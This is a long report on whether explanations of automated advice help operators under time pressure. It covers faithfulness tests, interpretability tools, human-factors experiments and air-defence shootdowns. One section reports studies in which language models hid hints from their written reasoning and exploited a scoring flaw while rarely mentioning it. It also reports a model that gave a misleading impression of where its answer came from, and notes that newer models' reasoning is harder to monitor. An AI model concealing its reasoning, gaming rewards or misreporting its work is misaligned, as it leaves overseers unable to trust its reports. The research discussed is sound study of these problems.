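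Most of the forms described above belong to level 2, but an operator in a hurry may need levels 1 and 3 more. The notice that EASA wants crews to get before software lowers the landing gear is level 1 information, and a pilot can use it without being told the reason for the action. How soon the pressure is likely to fall is level 3 information, and a nurse who has it can decide whether there is time to check anything. The levels therefore do not indicate importance or display order, and a designer with room for one line could reasonably use it for level 3.

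Boyce and colleagues tested the scheme with 45 college students, who monitored a simulated robot using displays that showed level 1, levels 1 and 2, or all three. The displays did not significantly affect the students' situation awareness or workload, and trust rose only in the group that saw levels 1 and 2. The robot was an icon that moved along a predefined path, so the hazards on the display could at most explain why someone had drawn the path that way. A display can therefore include all three levels and still show reasons that had no effect on what the system did.

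### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Asking experts whether an explanation makes sense is a poor test of whether it is true to the system. A surgeon will approve of a heatmap that highlights the tumour, even if the software relied on a ruler placed beside it. Researchers get better evidence by changing the system or its inputs and checking whether the explanation predicts the effect.

One way to check an explanation is to remove the inputs it ranks as most important. If the output barely changes, the ranking was wrong. In the example with two signs and an interaction, removing A lowers the risk by 40 points and removing B lowers it by 30. The Shapley values of 30 and 20 put the signs in the right order but are each 10 points too low, so they would pass a test that checks only the ranking. A hospital that wants nurses to subtract the numbers on the screen should ask for a test that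 also checks the amounts.

Testing an explanation by removing the inputs it marks as important is harder with images. A photograph with a black patch is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's output may change because of the patch itself, not because of what it covered. In a 2019 study, Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by deleting the pixels that attribution methods rated most important from every training image, then training a new network on what was left. With several popular methods, the new network did no worse than one trained on images with pixels deleted at random, so those methods had not found the pixels that mattered most.

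Another test is to replace a model's trained weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this to image-recognition networks in 2018, layer by layer, until the networks had lost everything they had learned. Heatmaps that depend on what a network learned should change greatly. Some did, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and a variant of it, kept producing nearly the same maps. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, which looks convincing whatever the network is doing. Passing this test shows only that a method responds to the weights; it could still pick out the wrong inputs. The test takes little effort, however, and a supplier whose heatmaps fail it has no basis for calling them explanations.

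Written reasoning needs a different test, because nobody can remove from a network the cause that a sentence describes. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should have included it.

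Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator should not take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

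The hint test detects only influences that researchers have planted. A model that always mentioned the professor might still omit other influences, so the test is most informative when a model fails. A supplier could adapt the test to a particular job. For a triage assistant, the supplier could add an irrelevant detail to emergency calls, such as the caller's accent, find the calls where the detail changes the priority, and count how often the written reasons mention it.

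Those results are from old models, and the problem has probably grown. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A more capable model needs to write down less of its reasoning, so what it does write may reveal less about how it reached an answer.

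### Translating internal activity into text

If a language model's written reasoning is incomplete, researchers can try to read the calculations underneath it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then produces words from them. The activations carry the information the model is working with, but nobody can read them directly.

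Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy receives an activation and describes it in a short text. The other receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. If it succeeds, the text must carry much of the information that was in the numbers. The researchers score the pair as follows:

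score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. The trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score measures how much the text conveys to the second copy, not whether the text is true. Two people who had agreed on a code, for example, could exchange information in false sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

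Many of the descriptions still got details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the reconstruction score is a weak guide to whether any single claim is true.

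The researchers could count these errors because they had the passage to compare with. They had no such record of what a model was working out internally, so they relied on indirect tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. Before it had written the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted the change back into numbers and added these to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the second line changed as intended, usually ending in "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore picked up something that affected the output, though the method is far from exact.

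A case from the safety checks on the same model is closer to an operator's problem. A user asked the model to work out a sum with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and had gone back to that figure. Another method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account. The user got the right answer but a misleading impression of where it came from. If the tool had been right and the model wrong, the same omission would have hidden the error.

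Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then checking these by other means. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, but that the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team has also moved its main effort from explaining networks completely to safety work that can help within about 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". A hospital or an army should therefore not plan on having a complete account of a large model soon.

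Some newer tools produce claims that are easier to check than a written description. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to take a pattern of activations and generate example texts that should produce the same pattern. Anyone with access to the original model can run an example through it and measure how closely the activations match. Feng reports that the examples reproduced unfamiliar activations better than descriptions like Anthropic's did. A person still has to work out what the examples have in common, and may get it wrong.

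An operator in a hurry doesn't have time to read these descriptions. A language model has a new set of activations for every word or part of a word. If each of 500 sets had a 100-word description, reading them all would take about three and a half hours. An automatic monitor could process them faster and show the operator a one-line warning, but the operator would then depend on the monitor as well. The full descriptions are more useful to engineers before the system goes into service and to investigators after something has gone wrong.

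### What fits into seconds, minutes and hours

The table below sorts the forms by how much time the operator has left to check. The divisions are approximate, and a hospital should replace them with times measured on its own staff.

| Time left | What an operator could use | What to prepare in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 seconds | A readable score, one counterfactual, a projected time, or a warning about bad data | Practice with the display, and knowledge of the system's usual mistakes |
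| A few minutes | Three or four attributions with any large interaction, a heatmap, similar cases with their records, or a short written rationale | An explanation of what the attributions compare the case with |
| Hours or more | The full model if it is readable, complete written reasoning, or translated activations | Stored inputs and the exact software version, so that others can repeat the analysis |

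An explanation that can be read in seconds may take longer to calculate. Sampling thousands of combinations for a Shapley value uses up some of the nurse's time to respond if the software starts only when the alarm sounds. Faithfulness tests, such as scrambling the model's weights, also have to be done beforehand because nobody can run them during an emergency. They should cover the version of the explanation that operators will see. If a designer tests all 23 attributions but displays only the top three, the tests do not show that those three are sufficient.

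Many systems also consist of several programs that run in sequence. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB point out that each program and the combination must then be transparent, which they call highly challenging. For example, a faithful heatmap may show why one program classified a boat as military, but not why the alert appeared at the top of the officer's screen, if another program ranked it there by giving the most weight to the boat's speed and course.

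Any short explanation of a complicated system will be incomplete. The system with two warning signs needs four numbers to describe it fully, one each for neither sign, A alone, B alone and both together. A display with a starting risk and a credit for each sign has only three numbers, which cannot represent every possible set of four. With 23 signs, each either present or absent, a full description could need more than eight million numbers. The display can still be faithful, since sign A did raise the estimate by more than sign B. Whether it is misleading depends on how the operator uses it. The missing number is harmless if a nurse only wants to know which sign to check first, but it leads to the wrong treatment if the sensor is loose and she subtracts the credit for its sign from the estimate.

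A faithfulness test must therefore be paired with a check on what the designer has left out. One practical method is to collect and count cases in which an expert would act differently with the full information than with the short version. If poor signal quality accounts for most of those cases, the display should mention signal quality before any reason for the alarm, even though this does not explain how the system calculated the score. A designer can also mislead people with true statements by choosing what to omit, and a faithfulness test alone would not reveal it.

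## Testing explanations with operators under time pressure

Engineers can show that an explanation is faithful without testing it on nurses, but finding out whether it helps nurses make better decisions takes an experiment. Researchers give one group of operators the advice and the explanation, give another group only the advice, set a deadline, and compare the groups' decisions. They have run experiments roughly like this on vehicle dispatching, logic puzzles, luggage screening and flying. Whether an explanation seems to have helped often depends on what the researchers measured.

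### What to measure

The two most useful figures are the share of right advice that operators accept (the hit rate) and the share of wrong advice that they reject (the correct rejection rate). A low hit rate means underreliance, and a low correct rejection rate means overreliance. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that turn out right, mixes the two rates.

Suppose that nurses judge 200 alerts, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong. All the numbers in this table are invented.

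| What the nurses do | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts rejected | Accuracy | Wrong alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the advice alone | 80% | 60% | 75% | 20 |
| See explanation A | 90% | 60% | 82.5% | 20 |
| See explanation B | 80% | 90% | 82.5% | 5 |
| Accept every alert without looking | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50 |

Explanations A and B raise accuracy by the same amount, but nurses catch no more errors with A than with the advice alone. A is still useful because 15 more patients get treatment they need. If the hospital wanted an explanation to help nurses catch false alarms, however, A has failed, and reporting only accuracy would hide this. The last row shows that a completely inattentive nurse can also reach 75%.

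Many researchers report a more refined measure called sensitivity, or *d*′, which describes how well people tell right advice from wrong:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Sensitivity does not solve the problem, because with explanation A it rises from 1.09 to 1.53 even though the nurses act on just as many wrong alerts. Readers of such a study should look for the two separate rates.

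Some researchers average decision time over correct decisions only, which leaves out anyone who read slowly and then got the answer wrong. Researchers usually measure workload by asking operators to rate it, for example from 1 to 10 after each decision. A display that changes no decisions but lowers workload may still be worth having, since a nurse with attention to spare might notice that the patient is bleeding.

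### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

The experiment closest to the nurse's problem comes from the University of Western Australia. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Software called the Recommender suggested one vehicle, and participants accepted or rejected the suggestion.

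*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), from the same research group, describes a version of the task. Two vehicles are available, and the better one depends on arrival time, how easily others could spot it, and fuel use. The weights of these factors vary by mission, and might be 80%, 10% and 10%. Rain and other conditions along the route change the vehicles' scores, and a map shows where they apply. The basic display shows the weight the Recommender used for each factor. The more transparent display adds bar charts of each vehicle's calculated score, a symbol for every condition included, and the amount added or subtracted.

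When the Recommender is wrong, it has missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. In a hypothetical example, rain raises the first vehicle's fuel use from 20 units to 28, while the second vehicle uses 24. If the Recommender misses the rain, the first vehicle's bar shows 20 and has no rain symbol. Anyone who compares the bar with the map can find the mistake.

Tatasciore and Loft's participants used the advice less accurately and reported more workload when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. The more transparent display improved accuracy, and people trusted it more and found it easier to use, but it did not cancel the harm done by the shorter deadline. To illustrate with invented numbers again, suppose people score 80% with the basic display and 84% with the transparent one when they have 25 seconds, and 72% and 76% when they have 12. The transparent display adds 4 points at either deadline,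 which makes up for only half of the 8 points lost to the shorter one. A designer could cite this experiment to justify providing an explanation, but not to justify allowing less time.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that most of the improvement came from people accepting more correct advice, and that the transparent display also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general. The display therefore worked more like explanation A than explanation B.

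The same pattern appears across the group's work. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the group's vehicle experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. With more transparency, people accepted more correct advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more, but they did not reject more incorrect advice. In one of the group's experiments, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted 94% of correct advice with the more transparent display and 88% with a less transparent one, but the amount of incorrect advice they rejected did not differ overall.

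The display contained the evidence of every mistake, yet it did not help people find more of them. One likely reason is that comparing several bars with a map takes much of the effort of doing the task unaided. People may also treat the explanation as a substitute for checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes an experiment in which participants could verify the advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. Those with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

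Some studies have found otherwise. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes experiments in which people accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. It also made people depend more on the automation, which helps unless the automation is wrong, when it does harm.

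### Confidence labels and explanations on request

If people lack the time to check everything, the software could flag which advice to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with a limit of 25 seconds per mission. The software that advised them, called the Recommender, was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label marking the advice as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had been taught that these meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time.

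The labels appeared equally often, so by those figures about 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations carried the lower-confidence label. A student who closely checked only the missions with that label would have looked at most of the errors. When confidence was lower, students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice, took longer and reported more workload. Overall they did no better than students without labels, and the more transparent display did not help them use the labels better.

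The percentages may explain why. The students chose between two vehicles, so a student with no time to check should accept advice that is 60% likely to be right, because the other choice is right only 40% of the time. The lower label was therefore a reason to check the advice but not to reject it. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots received advice on dealing with ice on the aircraft, and a display of the software's changing confidence made them less prone to automation bias. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could gain by rejecting it automatically, and some reported doing so. A confidence label is probably most useful to an operator in a hurry when a low reading means that the advice is more likely wrong than right.

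Another option is to show operators an explanation only when they ask for one. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. The students had up to 24 seconds to decide in one experiment and 30 in the other. They asked for the fuller display on 39% and 43% of missions. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Twelve of the 73 students and 21 of the 88 never asked for it. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

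In these two experiments, even students who always had the fuller display were not significantly better overall at telling right advice from wrong. Practice seems to have mattered in the second experiment, though, where students completed three blocks of 50 missions. The fuller display made no difference in the first block, but in the third, students using it were better at this than students using the basic one. A test of only half an hour could therefore lead evaluators to reject a display that would help a practised crew.

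*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) links the benefit of transparency to people's ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions, which may be relevant to selecting and training operators. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants whose trust was inappropriate got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their use of the advice, and one like it would be even less useful to an operator with 12 seconds to act.

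### Advice before or after a first judgment

Designers can also change when the advice appears. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following a list of rules. A simulated AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a short reason that people could check against the rules. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

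In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without a clock on the screen. Once they had worked against the clock, they kept up the same pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In a second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked either with or without a clock for the whole 20 minutes. The clock recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer. Overreliance here means the share of the AI's inferior or wrong suggestions that people adopted.

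| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no clock | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, clock | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no clock | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, clock | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Accuracy differs little between people who see the AI's advice before answering and those who see it after. Under time pressure, however, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and adopted many more of the AI's inferior suggestions. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 for someone who answers first, and would get more right in total. They would also adopt about seven inferior or wrong suggestions instead of four. The better order therefore depends on the job. An office clearing minor cases might accept the extra bad suggestions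 in exchange for speed, but an air-defence crew deciding whether to fire should not.

Both arrangements were much better than no advice. People who worked alone were right 51% of the time under time pressure and 66% of the time without it. When time is short, removing imperfect advice can do more harm than keeping it.

People who overrelied in the first half of the session generally did so in the second half too, but a personality questionnaire did not reliably identify them in advance. In an exploratory analysis of people who saw a mixture of arrangements under time pressure, answering first raised the overreliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% but did not help the others. A training session could show which operators would benefit from making their own judgment first, if they have time to do so.

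The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who gave people less time either to form a first judgment or to reconsider it after seeing the advice. Shortening the time for the first judgment had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time to reconsider usually made people rely on the advice less, perhaps because they stuck with their first answer. So people in a hurry do not always defer to machines.

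### Screening luggage and matching faces

Experiments with shorter deadlines have mostly tested advice given without explanations, so they cannot show whether explanations work. They do show the problems an explanation would have to overcome.

In 2022 Rieger and Manzey published an experiment in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search an X-ray image of luggage. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that the shorter limit affected performance with or without a decision aid, and that people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. By contrast, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, describe luggage-screening research in which time pressure harmed performance only when people worked without an aid. They also cite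 a medical search task in which a highly reliable aid compensated for the shorter time, but people examined the X-rays less.

A third result, from *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, is less favorable to the aid. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% under greater time pressure, and people were slightly less accurate with the automation (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). Differences in the quality of the aids may explain some of the disagreement among these results. A hurried screener who copies a very accurate aid will do well on average but badly on the bags where the aid is wrong.

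Hua and colleagues planted errors to see what happens in those cases. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated face-recognition system's verdict and could change their answer, but could not look at the faces again. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told participants this.

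The advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it helped most when people had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. Yet participants would have done much better by accepting every verdict, because they overruled many right ones and corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones. When the system was wrong, accuracy after people saw its verdict fell by 44% of its earlier level with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that time pressure made people accept more errors. But each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, and the whole experiment contained six, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

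### Soldiers, pilots and doctors

Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators and had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. Some scenarios were clear-cut, while in others an attack offered a military advantage but posed a high risk to civilians or infrastructure. After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

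Participants rated their own responsibility at 69 on average with the AI's recommendation and 75 without it. The average was 71 when they had 4 seconds to decide and 73 when they had 15, and the deadline had the strongest effect in the morally difficult scenarios. These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and feeling less responsible does not make an officer less responsible. Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but the effect they report on decisions is a difference between types of scenario. They give no separate rate for accepting wrong advice, so the experiment is evidence of how people feel when they share a decision with software, but does not establish whether they catch its errors.

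In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people an AI's advice on classifying prices, with or without the features behind it. The explanations appeared to have two opposite effects. They made people less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. But they also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who saw it that way followed more of its wrong advice. The study varied only the explanation, not people's trust in the AI or their sense of its responsibility, so the evidence for the second effect is correlational. It also didn't test people in an emergency. If the two effects offset each other, though, an explanation might not change how many errors people catch.

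The most experienced operators in these studies were 24 US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flying hours. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave them four tasks to do at once in a simple simulator: respond to warning lights within five seconds, follow radio instructions, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks. When software calculated that the workload was too high, it either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. In half the sessions, a more transparent display showed what the software was doing and why.

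The transparent display increased pilots' workload, made them worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next, and did not reliably increase their trust. They did better when the software asked before taking over. Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display by default, with explanations reserved for training, quieter phases of flight or moments when the pilot asks for one. Explanations on request need a separate test, because they did not improve decisions when offered to students. The experiment with pilots did not measure how often they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, so it cannot show whether the display that added workload also protected against errors.

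Researchers have tested doctors with planted errors, though without such tight deadlines. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with 457 US clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have been a warning, but few clinicians seem to have taken it as one.

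A 2024 experiment by Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two ways of explaining automated advice to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the relevant area of the image, and the other showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were right about 93% of the time with the marked area and 85% with the past cases. When the advice was wrong, marking the area did no better, and physicians were right only 24% of the time with it and 26% with the past cases. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either explanation was better than none.

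### How far these results apply to real crews

Only the student experiments here combine explanations, planted errors and enforced deadlines, so applying this evidence to working crews depends heavily on how well students represent them. Students were still improving when the vehicle experiments ended, and they could lose at most part of a bonus. An experienced controller might recognise a bad recommendation before reading any explanation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear control rooms and ship navigation, have generally reported better performance with transparency.

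However, experience does not remove the problem. Jabbour's clinicians followed biased advice even though they were working in their own field. The aviators' results differ from the students' mainly on workload, plausibly because of the tasks. The students only had to choose a vehicle, and the bar charts reduced the arithmetic involved. The aviators already had four tasks when the transparent display gave them one more thing to look at. An intensive care nurse, with several patients and other alarms, is more like the aviators.

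Puzzles have a different weakness, because everything needed to solve one is on the screen and each has a best answer that the researchers know. An alien's symptoms do not change while the participant is thinking, and the participant does not have to walk to a patient's bedside. The reasons in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments were also easy to check. Their finding about the order of advice could well apply to a dispatcher comparing a call with written criteria, but it may apply less to a doctor who has to judge how ill somebody looks.

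The vehicle experiments also tested explanations under favorable conditions. The Recommender combined a few known numbers, so the researchers could display its calculation exactly, and every mistake left a visible trace such as a missing symbol. A large neural network does not allow this, and a heatmap or a list of influential inputs may leave out the cause of an error. If an exact account of the calculation did not help people reject more wrong advice, a designer has little reason to expect that an approximate one will. An approximate explanation might still lead people to accept more right advice, because a plausible explanation can encourage them to agree whether or not it is exact, but it would encourage them to accept wrong advice in the same way.

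A claim that an explanation will help hurried operators catch a system's mistakes needs evidence from that system and those operators. There is better evidence that an explanation will help them accept good advice, provided that reading it does not compete with other urgent work.

### A test procedure

A hospital, an airline or a regulator could run such a test in a simulator or with recorded cases. For example, a hospital could test the blood-pressure alarm this way.

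The deadline should come from the time budget. If nurses usually have 30 seconds to spare but often have 10, the hospital should test both. Each trial should end when time runs out, and the testers should record missed deadlines separately from wrong decisions, because they are different problems. The nurses should also face their usual distractions, such as a second patient's alarm.

Each nurse should work under at least three conditions: no advice, advice alone, and advice with the explanation. The comparison with advice alone matters most, since without it testers may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the advice. A fourth condition could replace the explanation with a prompt to look at the patient, allowing the same amount of time. Testers should vary the order of the conditions and use equally difficult cases in each. They should also leave a break between slow and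 fast sessions, because Swaroop and colleagues found that people keep hurrying after a fast one.

The nurses need to train until they stop improving, which includes practicing with the explanation and getting feedback on which alerts were wrong. Testers can then measure how well nurses will perform after the first few weeks of using the system. They should also record how long the nurses took to reach that level, since many nurses at a hospital that relies on agency staff might never reach it.

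Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes, such as false alarms from a kinked line or from a patient with a rare heart rhythm. Only some of them should be visible in the explanation, because operators may come to assume that advice is right if its explanation looks normal. The testers should also include correct advice with a harmless flaw in the explanation, as the vehicle experiments did, so that nurses cannot succeed by rejecting everything that looks imperfect.

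A test must include enough wrong alerts to measure whether explanations help operators reject them. Suppose nurses reject 60% of wrong alerts with advice alone, and the hospital wants a good chance of detecting a rise to 70% when explanations are added. A standard calculation, which treats every judgment as independent, gives about 350 wrong alerts in each condition, or about 15 for each of 24 nurses. If a quarter of the alerts are wrong, each nurse would have to judge 60 alerts in each condition, which would take several hours. If the real system is wrong only one time in a hundred, the testers have to include errors more often than nurses would meet them at work. The nurses will then probably be more alert than usual, and the result is likely to be too favourable.

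Before seeing the results, the hospital should decide what would count as success. The formula used earlier for the value of reading an explanation can be adapted to compare the explanation with advice alone:

net gain = *p*·Δ*r*·*H* + (1 − *p*)·Δ*a*·*M* − *k*·Δ*t*

Here Δ*r* is the increase in the share of wrong advice rejected, Δ*a* is the increase in the share of right advice accepted, and Δ*t* is the number of extra seconds taken. If a quarter of the alerts are wrong (*p*), and the harms are as before, at 100 for following wrong advice (*H*), 40 for rejecting right advice (*M*) and 0.5 for each second of delay (*k*), then explanation A gains 3 before delay is subtracted, which justifies up to 6 extra seconds. Explanation B gains 7.5, which justifies up to 15. A hospital that only wants better outcomes on average could accept either, but one that relies on nurses to catch the system's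 errors should accept only B and say so in its requirement.

The test has to be repeated when developers retrain the model or change the display. Between tests, some organisations can plant errors in everyday work. Airports similarly project fictional threats onto X-ray images of real bags and record whether screeners spot them, as *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes. A fictional threat causes little more than a short delay at an airport, but a false alarm planted on a ward could lead a nurse to give a patient an unnecessary injection. A hospital should therefore plant errors only in the simulator.

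## How it has gone wrong in air defence and military targeting

Participants in these experiments who accepted bad advice lost at most part of a bonus. Military crews have killed hundreds of people by misjudging what an automated system was tracking. In two of these cases, official investigators established how much time the crews had, what their screens showed and how they responded.

### A climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

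On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combines radar tracks on shared displays and guides missiles to their targets. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's inquiry, had the system's data tapes, so his team could compare what the computers had recorded with what the crew told one another.

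The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and the ship fired seven minutes later. Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. During that time his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had briefly picked up a military code. It probably came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airport's range while the airliner flew on. Crew members then began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Shortly before launch, one of them reported it at 7,800 feet and descending, while the tapes showed it at about 12,000 feet and climbing.

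To check whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to read its altitude on a small screen, wait a few seconds and read it again. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. The ship had a list of scheduled flights, but this flight had left 27 minutes late. Fogarty's team concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part.

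The navy was investigating itself, and its account may put too much of the blame on the crew rather than the equipment. Later analysts pointed out that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reassigned the old number to a distant US aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have been given the US aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

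Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that Aegis had worked as designed, but he wanted the navy to look at ways of showing on the large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A crew member could read an upward arrow in under a second. It would have contradicted the reports that the aircraft was descending, which were the most alarming thing the captain was hearing, although it would not have explained any of the system's output.

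### Allied aircraft classified as missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and classifies them partly by how they fly. It can recommend a launch to its crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself.

A British military board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew therefore thought they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent the electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed, and the crew fired.

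The board found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew had trained on generic threats and had not learned to recognise false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not ask their headquarters what else was in the sky. The crew could check the classification only by waiting. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed, but a real missile could have killed the crew on the ground in the meantime.

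*Army of None*, a 2018 book by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, attributes the F/A-18 shootdown to a different mistake. By then crews were keeping their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently expecting to decide separately whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it launched.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in 2005. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But the Iraqi attack was light, with Patriots engaging nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

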